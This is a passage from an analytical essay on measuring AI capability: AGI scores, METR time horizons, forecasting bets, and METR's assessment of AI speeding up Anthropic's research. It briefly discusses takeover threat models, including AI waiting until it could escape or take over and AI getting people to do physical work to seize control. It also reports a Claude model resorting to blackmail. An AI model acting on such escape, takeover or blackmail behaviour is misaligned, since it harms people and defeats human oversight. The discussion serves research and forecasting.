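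Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, so he reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 when the exact value is zero. If the substitute number were ten times larger, the result would be about 20%. His preferred measure averages the results over a range of rules, from the harmonic mean to the ordinary average, and gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%. He notes that these are close to GPT-5 Pro's 18% on ARC-AGI-2 and GPT-4's 6% on a hard reasoning test. Two matches on two different tests are weak support for his measure, especially since scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose quickly afterwards.

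The appropriate average depends on the danger. A system that forgets everything overnight might be unable to run a secret plan for months, and the geometric mean reflects that by giving it a score of zero. The geometric mean would also give zero to a system that forgets everything but can design a pathogen in one sitting. The ordinary average can overstate danger, since it can rise when a model learns to recognise musical notes, which makes no difference to most dangers. For a particular threat, a better method is to list the abilities it requires, find the one the system is weakest at, and ask whether written notes, tools or human help could make up for that weakness.

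Hendrycks and colleagues define several dangerous kinds of AI separately from AGI. Their "Pandemic AI" can engineer and produce a new pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI" can carry out complex attacks on systems such as power grids. "Self-Sustaining AI" can operate indefinitely, gather resources and defend itself. They say some of these could arrive before AGI, so a low AGI score does not rule them out.

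### Who chooses the weights?

In *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Leif Hancox-Li and Andrew Smart argued that any definition of human-level AI contains judgements about which abilities are worth having, and that a wider public should take part in those judgements. In 2025, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues compared intelligence to health and well-being, which people can't define without some view of what is desirable. They criticised definitions, such as universal intelligence, that present these value judgements as purely technical choices.

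The table of GPT-5's scores shows how much the choice of weights can affect the total. With equal weights, GPT-5 gets 57%. It would get 44% if storing long-term memories counted for 30% of the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, and 66% if knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics each counted double.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable, and say they chose equal ones to prioritize breadth. They also publish the separate scores, so anyone can recalculate the total with different weights. This largely answers the complaint about hidden weights, but not the question of who chose the ten abilities. Aguilera Briones gives them partial credit because they took the list from a theory they can't revise to suit a result, but still decide how to adapt human tests to machines and how to combine the scores.

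A deeper difficulty is that the theory describes how abilities vary among people. Someone who is excellent at mathematics can normally remember a conversation from yesterday, so a person's good score on one test is some evidence of how they would do on others. GPT-5, however, got full marks in mathematics and zero for storing memories. Testing each ability separately reduces this problem, but a test may still measure something different in a machine than in a person.

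Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are also wary of ARC, which Chollet and others promoted partly to encourage new approaches. They argue that it has become another leaderboard, with media attention pushing researchers to chase the top score. Its defenders can answer that a public test with secret questions exposes weaknesses that companies might not advertise. ARC-AGI-3's launch scores did expose such weaknesses. ARC has had both effects, but neither establishes whether a high score means a system is intelligent.

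A measurement can be accurate even when people's values determine what is measured. A government concerned about biological weapons, for example, has good reason to test knowledge of pathogens rather than musical judgement. But those values need to be stated, because a total score that is useful for planning schools may be useless in preparing for a pandemic.

### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which avoids choosing weights for ten abilities by measuring the difficulty of a task in human time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results automatically. METR estimates a model's horizon as follows:

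1. Skilled professionals attempt each task. METR averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean. If it can't get a reliable time, it uses an expert's estimate or a time from its own checks of the task.
2. The AI attempts each task, typically six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it passes through 80%.

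Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the curve as:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time, α is how able the AI is, and β is how sharply its success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. These two figures imply a β of about 0.56, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by about 0.57. GPT-5 should therefore succeed at a task of about four and a half hours 36% of the time. Extending the curve to shorter tasks gives 99% success only on tasks of about half a minute. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks and the result would be highly sensitive to faulty tasks.

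An AI with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. The two hours measure the person's time, not how long the AI can work alone, and the AI usually finishes much faster. Its chance of success also varies from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who could tell these groups apart in advance could use the model far more safely than the 50% figure suggests.

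The human baseline is also modest, because the people METR timed were skilled but new to the task, much like a freelancer or a recent hire. According to *General capability* (Lewis, 2026), METR found that its own staff completed some tasks from their everyday work about ten times as fast as outsiders. A "two-hour task" could therefore take a quarter of an hour for someone who knows the project.

### Running out of tasks

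GPT-4's 50% horizon was about 4 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, reached 293 minutes, and less than three months later Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours (719 minutes). But *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval is wide because the model could do so many of the tasks that few remained to show where it would start to fail.

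METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people 8 hours or less. An expanded set contained 31 tasks of at least 8 hours, but METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) says that METR had measured human times for only five. Timing people on one month-long task would take about 640 hours of skilled work, assuming about four attempts, and some of the people might fail.

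In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that its tasks could not give reliable values above 16 hours. The model's 80% horizon was still within the measurable range. Newer models may therefore lack a higher figure because METR has too few tasks to measure one, rather than because progress has stopped.

On 20 November 2026, METR published a broader update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Its full title includes the claim that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, such as designing a new test of AI systems. METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed tests useful, but they rated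 newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. These ratings can't be automated, so part of the new evidence again depends on expert judgement.

Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect any one model's horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis with different assumptions about those times. The doubling time never changed by 10% or more, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is too, but the doubling time stays the same. The trend could still be distorted if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, because the longest tasks would then appear shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler didn't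 have the data to check this.

### A ruler with unequal marks

Lewis raises a more basic objection. To say that AI is speeding up, or that one model was a bigger advance than another, people need a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius represents the same change in temperature. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability is such a scale, and that this includes benchmark scores, Epoch's capabilities index and pretraining loss.

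Lewis gives an example from METR's chart, where Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6's was 426 minutes longer. If capability rises in proportion to the horizon, the upgrade to Opus 4.6 was a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis also found that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to roughly 6 more percentage points on METR's tasks. On that scale, the same upgrade was worth only about 8 percentage points.

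He suspects that the curve is exponential partly because the time a person needs for a task may grow exponentially as the task gets harder. A child might need weeks with a textbook to solve a problem that a mathematics student solves in an hour, but few people would say that the student is hundreds of times as able. If this is right, steady improvement in an AI would appear as exponential growth in its time horizon.

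Nguyen and Fithian found a related irregularity by estimating how hard each of 228 tasks is for 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Extending an AI system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian propose a better-fitting curve, but they don't dispute that METR's measured horizons have grown exponentially.

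Lewis also questions the apparent acceleration in 2024. METR took its shortest tasks from a different collection than most of the longer ones, and the longer tasks may separate strong models from weak ones more sharply. If so, steady improvement would look faster once models had mastered the short tasks, which happened at about the time of the apparent acceleration. He calls the same explanation for Epoch's index "far from conclusive", since models trained to reason arrived in the same period and could have caused a real acceleration.

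METR can reply that people don't need equal units to use the time horizon, because the date when a model first does most week-long software tasks is the same on every scale. Rankings also stay the same on a distorted scale, and applying a safety rule triggered by a particular ability only requires knowing whether the model has it. Lewis accepts that rankings mostly hold, and recommends arguing about specific effects, such as security incidents or unemployment. His objection does undermine claims that assume equal units, such as "AI is twice as capable as last year" or a sceptic's claim that progress has slowed because benchmark scores are rising by fewer points.

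### Slopes, reliability and missing abilities

With a shared chart, people could disagree about a specific number, the time it takes for the time horizon to double. METR's doubling time for 2019 to 2025 was 196 days, but its estimate for the period since 2024 was 109 days with the original tasks and 89 with the expanded set. Starting from Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours, models would reach tasks that take a working month (about 167 hours) in two years if the horizon doubled every 196 days, and in eleven months if it doubled every 89. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that the faster pace would end in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error took up a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets. Both the date and the explanation can be tested.

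Forecasters have already had to revise their estimates. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By March she thought this was much too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* she guessed over 100 hours, but doubted that METR could build the tasks to check. The fastest curve in the scenario *AI 2027* was too high. It put the 80% horizon at about 4 hours at the end of 2025, but the record was only 1.5 hours in April 2026.

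Another dispute is whether horizons on tidy tasks carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would delay the forecasts by about five doublings, or fifteen months at the faster pace, without changing their slope. Naam says the gap is growing, which would mean the slope for real work is lower too. Repeated measurements of the same kinds of work could show whether the gap is constant or growing.

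How reliable a model must be depends on the risk. A company can't leave its accounts to a model that fails one time in five, but a criminal who can use one to attack a thousand computer networks may need it to succeed only once. In AI research, a 50% success rate may be enough if a program can quickly discard the failures, but it is much less useful if it takes months to tell good results from bad ones.

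METR's open-ended tasks therefore bear directly on step 2 of the standard risk argument. Newsroom America reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and that METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. Someone who expects recursive self-improvement soon can say that judgement will improve as coding did, or that better coding will make up for weak judgement. A sceptic can say that choosing a research direction will remain a bottleneck because training has no quick way to reward it. If METR's researchers start using tests that AI designed without their help, the sceptic will no longer be able to cite test design as an example of this bottleneck.

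## Attempts to make the self-improvement dispute testable, 2017 to 2026

METR's open-ended tasks are one way to look for early signs of recursive self-improvement. People have wanted such signs for years, partly because critics say that no observation made before an AI catastrophe could disprove predictions of one. Since 2017, both sides have tried to answer this criticism with definitions, bets and measurements.

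### The charge and the reply

Yudkowsky agreed that no clear warning would come, but he took this as a reason to prepare early. In a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, he described an experiment in which a room filled with smoke while students completed a questionnaire. Students responded 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when two actors in the room ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially safe to leave. He thought no event would do this for AGI, because people could explain away any milestone, as they had with Deep Blue's victory at chess.

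At a conference where several famous AI researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky also asked them for the least impressive achievement that they were very confident nobody would manage within two years. After a silence, two of them suggested a robot that puts away dishes without breaking them and a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas. The question was fair, and people who expect a catastrophe should have to answer it too. Yudkowsky predicted that people would go on arguing about the signs until shortly before AGI arrived, but they would also be arguing if AGI were a century away.

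Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, criticised the classic arguments in a 2018 talk and a 2020 interview. He took risks from AI seriously, but thought Bostrom and Yudkowsky had relied on a sudden jump from weak systems to one very powerful system. He also questioned their treating a machine's abilities and its goals as separate problems. If developers improve both together, they may discover bad goals while the system is still weak. Both criticisms concern how AI development goes, so people can check them as it proceeds.

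The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, made the charge more bluntly in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They were responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book predicts that AI trained by present methods will acquire alien preferences and kill everyone once it is powerful enough. Barnett and his co-founders argue that a theory with no testable predictions about earlier systems is "functionally unfalsifiable", though they don't demand an existing hostile superintelligence as proof.

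Yudkowsky and Soares offered some evidence from current systems, including a Claude model that resorted to blackmail and a version of Grok that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answered that such behaviour is all too human, so it fits a theory of "human drives" better than one of alien drives. Their own theory has a similar weakness. People blackmail, cheat, flatter and kill, so almost any misconduct by a model trained on human writing would fit it. When inputs designed to confuse models make them act strangely, Barnett and colleagues dismiss the behaviour as a poor guide to future systems.

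Barnett and colleagues also point out that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point reply, suggests, much as Bostrom did in 2014, that AI systems might not try to kill everyone unless they know they could escape or take over.

A threshold effect can be real and still give little warning. A town behind a levee stays dry as the river rises from one metre to four, then floods when it reaches five, so dry streets are no evidence that the levee is high enough. But anyone who predicts a flood can measure the river and the levee, and should be able to report both heights. People who predict an AI catastrophe likewise need to identify something measurable that rises before it happens.

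Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is a sharp threshold. They compare future AI to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but could not easily take over the world. They expect AI to pass through a similar middle stage, in which developers can notice problems and correct them. How much this would help depends on whether that stage lasts years or days, a question Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in 2008.

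### A slow takeoff in the economic statistics

Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, proposed a way to answer that question without measuring intelligence. He defined a slow takeoff, in a passage quoted by AI Impacts, as one in which world output doubles within some four-year period that ends before the first one-year period in which it doubles. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argued that AI would probably transform the world gradually, because somebody would build a slightly worse version of AGI before anybody built AGI itself, and the worse version would already have enormous effects.

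A "slow" takeoff in this sense is still fast by current standards. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, while the world economy now grows by roughly 3%. Bostrom had reserved "slow" for takeoffs that last decades or centuries, so he might call the same events "moderate". Christiano also argued that a slow takeoff meant AI would have a large impact sooner, since weaker systems would already be changing the world. In a 2021 discussion of the essay with Christiano, Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually think that AI's large impact is still some way off.

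The definition uses figures that statisticians already collect, but it doesn't directly test whether AI improves smoothly. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could develop gradually and still have little effect on total output until it was nearly transformative. Suppose AI accounts for 0.1% of the economy and grows at a constant rate, while everything else grows by 3% a year. If AI triples every year, world output more than doubles in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff counts as slow. If AI grows tenfold every year, output rises by only about 26% in those four years, so the takeoff counts as fast.

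A slow takeoff would also be easier to confirm than a fast one. It would be confirmed as soon as a four-year doubling of output finished, perhaps years before the most dramatic changes. A fast takeoff would be confirmed only after output had doubled within a year, and might never be confirmed if humanity lost control first. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objects to using output in this way. For instance, a laboratory could build a system that nobody can control before selling enough to affect world output.

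Christiano's definition weakens the charge that Yudkowsky's view is compatible with any outcome. Yudkowsky named several events that he thought were likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, including a doubling of the world economy in any four-year period before the world ends. Such a doubling would be evidence against his view. Betting on it is awkward, though, because he could collect his winnings only when the end of the world looked close.

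### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a disagreement that would be settled sooner. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students whose problems require original proofs. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win a gold medal in one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance of a gold medal.

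Yudkowsky won in July 2025. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that an experimental model reached the gold standard under the same time limits as the students, without tools or internet access. Google DeepMind's system did so too. Both systems solved five of the six problems and failed the last, so Christiano's more confident prediction, about the hardest problem, held.

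The result was weak evidence about who was right more generally. Yudkowsky had thought an AI gold medal twice as likely as Christiano had. Someone who had trusted them equally and judged them only by this bet should have moved from even odds to two to one in Yudkowsky's favour. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have moved only to about 1.1 to one in Christiano's favour. Both men had expected no gold medal, and neither had studied the subject much.

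Christiano said beforehand that a gold medal might lead him to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he warned that the bet had little bearing on the deeper dispute, because his theory of gradual progress applies best to crowded fields where companies invest heavily, and few had invested in automated proofs. He and Yudkowsky had also looked for a clear disagreement about something Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, but could not find one that would be settled in time. When the gold medal came, one commenter on the bet had lost track of which theories had produced the disagreement.

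### Twenty-two forecasters look for a better question

The Forecasting Research Institute searched for useful questions more systematically in April and May 2023. It brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for events by 2030 that would change their minds about the risk of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100.

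| Forecast (group median) | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI exceeds humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

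The third row of the table matters most for definitions. The two groups worked from the same written definition of powerful AI and agreed almost exactly about whether it would arrive this century. They disagreed about what would happen next, including how soon AI would far surpass people, whether it would develop deadly goals, and how well society would respond. A better definition of AGI would not have removed that disagreement. Ignorance of each other's arguments was not a good explanation either, since each group could summarise the other's well.

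One of the best short-term questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one of twenty percentage points. Questions about near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress did even less to separate the groups.

That 5% depends partly on the scale, because a large change in the sceptics' views can look small in percentage points. If their final estimate rose tenfold, from 0.12% to 1.2%, this would also close about 5% of the gap in percentage points. But the worried group's estimate would then be about 17 times the sceptics' instead of about 167 times, which would close nearly half the gap measured in ratios.

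### From self-improvement to a speed-up

In April 2025 the scenario *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, measured self-improvement with a "progress multiplier", which compares a laboratory's research progress with what it would achieve without AI. If the multiplier is 1.5, a week of work with AI's help produces as much progress in methods as a week and a half without it. In the scenario, the multiplier reaches 1.5 in early 2026, 2 later that year and 3 in January 2027. A superhuman programmer follows in March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher in August and superintelligence by the end of the year.

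When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's own median was already somewhat later than its dates. In December 2025 he and his colleagues published a new model that put fully automated programming several years later than their earlier model had, largely because they expected less speed-up before full automation. The revision gave observers something to check in 2026.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cites Anthropic's statement in May 2026 that Claude had written 80% of the code added to the company's software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines and ignores their quality.

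Even a true eightfold gain in coding would make research only about 1.8 times as fast if coding took half of a researcher's time, because the other half would take as long as before. The share of code that AI writes is even less informative. AI could write 80% of the code because engineers type as much as before and total output has grown fivefold, or because total output is unchanged and engineers type only a fifth of it.

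Anthropic also surveyed its staff on how much AI helped them. In a May review of the company's risk report, METR (2026) judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier research had shown how badly people answer such questions. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before it could do all of it.

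### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR then examined Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August to October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the work. METR studied internal results for released and unreleased models, along with data on computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice the earlier pace on well-defined tasks. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have improved its models 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, rather than twice as fast.

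According to Lorica, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. The main public measure is Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index, so calling progress "twice as fast" also assumes that each point on the index represents an equal improvement, which Lewis disputes. The choice of starting date can change the result even more. In Anthropic's April 2026 figures, its index had risen 1.86 times as fast since Claude Opus 4.5 as before it, but 4.28 times as fast since Opus 4.6, released less than three months later.

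METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. Outsiders therefore cannot check that evidence. METR could still publish its main conclusions, including that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. He repeats a suggestion that Congress should subpoena the company.

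News reports sometimes dropped the qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens by saying that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. It omits that this applies only to well-defined tasks, where Epoch and others have found AI strongest.

The result did count against some forecasts. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one. Mowshowitz describes the measured pace as several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. The comparison needs care because the scenario's multiplier covers progress in methods, while METR's figure covers the models' overall improvement, which also depends on computing power.

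A factor of two matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), crossing it requires progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, with automation as a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version expressed less certainty, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Cotra believes Anthropic has now crossed it. Although the threshold is clearly defined,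 an estimate that ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 can't show whether a company is above or below 2.

### How much faster are the researchers?

Cotra also worked backwards from METR's result to the speed of the researchers. (She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.) Her calculation has three steps:

1. Models improve because of better methods and more training compute. If compute keeps growing as before, methods must improve more than twice as fast for the total pace to double. Had methods supplied half of the earlier progress, for example, they would have to improve three times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty in METR's figures, she uses a range of two to three times.
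2. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally and the computing power stays the same, the pace rises with the square root of the work. Researchers would therefore have to get through four to nine times as much.
3. Ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so it takes more and more work to maintain the faster pace. Cotra's rough estimate of the speed-up needed by now is tenfold.

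This is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report, but METR's complaints about the earlier survey are a reason not to rely on that agreement. The second step also depends heavily on the assumed weights of researchers' work and computing. If researchers' work counted for two-thirds of the result and computing for one-third, methods could improve three times as fast with about five times the work. With those weights reversed, the same improvement would take 27 times the work.

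Other people have used very different conversions. Earlier in 2026, Greenblatt estimated that making researchers four times as productive would make overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. Anthropic thought that doubling overall progress would take about a fortyfold productivity gain. Two people could therefore accept the same survey of researchers and still disagree about whether the company was near its threshold.

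### Is there a self-sustaining loop?

AI can speed up research without starting a self-sustaining loop. Suppose that each generation of models makes researchers 50% faster, and that the first generation took six months to build. If each new generation requires 50% more work than the last, one will arrive every six months. If it requires only 30% more, the gaps shrink to 5.2 months and then 4.5. If it requires 70% more, they lengthen to 6.8 months and then 7.7. AI helps just as much in all three cases, but only the second leads towards an intelligence explosion. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" reaches superintelligence within a year. METR's single estimate can't show whether it will compound, but repeating the measurement over several generations could.

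The first case may also explain two seemingly conflicting statements from Google DeepMind. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reports that the company had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

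Both statements could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress might have slowed without AI's help, so AI could contribute a great deal while the index rose no faster than before. Kavukcuoglu may also have meant only that AI helps build its successors, which is a much weaker claim than saying that progress has measurably accelerated. Or the laboratory's view may have changed within a few weeks. Measuring the pace of progress after October would help decide between these explanations. Legislators who want to ban recursive self-improvement will have to decide whether the ban covers AI that only helps build its successors.

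Naam found in September 2026 that extrapolations of METR's chart increasingly exceed what AI does in internal work at OpenAI and Google, which is another reason for caution. If the same is true at Anthropic, a doubled pace on tests could mean a smaller gain in useful research. METR's interviews and redacted evidence may address this, but the public can't tell whether they do.

Salvaggio doubts that faster research on checkable tasks will lead to a self-improvement loop at all. He questions the "self" in self-improvement because, although a program can verify answers in code and mathematics, somebody still has to decide what to reward and notice when the goal needs to change. Without new input, he expects copies of one model to converge on the same ideas. He also points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's report shortly before the company began selling shares to the public.

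Salvaggio's main evidence is an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but chose hypotheses badly, made poor use of feedback and persisted with approaches that had clearly failed. This is good evidence against a self-improvement loop that needs no people. It is weaker evidence against METR's estimate, because Anthropic's researchers can choose the hypotheses and abandon the failures themselves. If agents in a later version of the experiment abandoned failed approaches and matched the human papers, Salvaggio would lose his best evidence that the loop still needs people.

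## Claims that AGI has arrived, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, researchers and executives have claimed several times that AGI is already here. Although these claims should be easier to settle than forecasts, because people can test the systems, there has been continued disagreement, mostly over whether the test results amount to AGI rather than over the results themselves.

### GPT-4 and the first announcements

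In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a report on their experiments with an early version of GPT-4. They asked it to draw a unicorn using code meant for diagrams, to prove in rhyme that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and to explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. Its answer to the last was to lay the eggs on the book in three rows of three and rest the laptop on top. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an early, incomplete AGI.

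"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" (Bubeck et al., 2023) took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement signed by 52 psychologists. The statement lists reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. Bubeck and colleagues reported that GPT-4 planned badly and did not learn from experience after its training, so the model fell short on at least two items. But the statement sets no threshold for how many of these abilities a system must have, or how well it must perform, so a reader could accept all the paper's results and still conclude that AGI had not yet arrived.

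According to Aguilera Briones, people largely agreed about what GPT-4 did and disputed only whether it counted as general intelligence. This account leaves out a factual objection from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models. He pointed out that outsiders couldn't see the training data, so they couldn't tell whether GPT-4 had worked out an answer or had seen something like it before. That difference would affect how well GPT-4 could be expected to handle unfamiliar problems.

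In October 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the AI researcher Peter Norvig published an essay called *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They argued that language models were general because they could handle almost any topic, many kinds of task and many languages, including tasks nobody had trained them for. They expected people to look back on these models as they now look back on ENIAC, a 1940s machine that had many faults but was the first general-purpose electronic computer.

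Agüera y Arcas defended this view again in September 2026. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Agüera y Arcas considers predicting the next word a special task, because doing it well requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar. In people, language is a separate faculty, and someone who loses it through brain damage may still play chess or do mathematics. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models have no such clean separation. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from much less reading. Bach judges intelligence by efficiency, as Chollet does, while Agüera y Arcas judges it by breadth.

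If a system needs only breadth to count as AGI, the chatbots of 2023 and the best models of 2026 all qualify. Someone can therefore agree that AGI arrived in 2023 without thinking that any system can yet do AI research, which step 2 of the standard risk argument requires.

### Human-level by which standard?

In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California, San Diego, argued that AI already had human-level intelligence. They held that general intelligence requires enough breadth and depth, but not perfection or a human way of thinking. It also does not require mastery of every field, they said, because no person has that. Their evidence included an experiment in which judges compared GPT-4.5 with a real person and picked the model as the human 73% of the time.

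Those conversations lasted about five minutes, whereas Metaculus requires two hours of determined questioning for "general" AI. The comment's standard also allows gaps that Hendrycks and colleagues treat as disqualifying, such as GPT-5's inability to store new long-term memories. Chen and his co-authors rightly point out that people don't deny general intelligence to a person with a serious weakness. But a gap that the standard allows may still prevent a system from running a company or a research programme.

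The policy analyst Dean Ball made the more easily checked claim that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition, which requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work. Cotra disagreed in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She pointed to useful things that people can do and Opus 4.5 could not, such as running a vending machine at a profit, and blamed its weak memory and inability to learn on the job. One failed task doesn't show that a system falls short on *most* work, but the best agent had completed 2.5% of freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index a few months earlier, which suggests that she was right.

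Cotra saw little point in arguing over the label and proposed a different milestone, "a completely self-sufficient AI population". AI systems would reach it if they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human had died. They would have to run power stations, mine quartz, make chips and build the robots that do this work. She thought this might happen within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

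Cotra's milestone is closely connected to the risk of AI killing everyone, because AI systems that did so before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves. She acknowledged that AI systems might take control much earlier by getting people to do the physical work. The milestone also depends on how widely people have deployed AI, as well as on what it can do. Cotra considers this an advantage, because she expects the AI industry to automate itself within a couple of years of being able to, and anyone who doubts this has a substantive disagreement with her.

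Nobody can run the decisive test. Observers would instead have to judge whether the few people still working in each part of the supply chain were necessary, and Cotra expects a period in which observers won't be sure.

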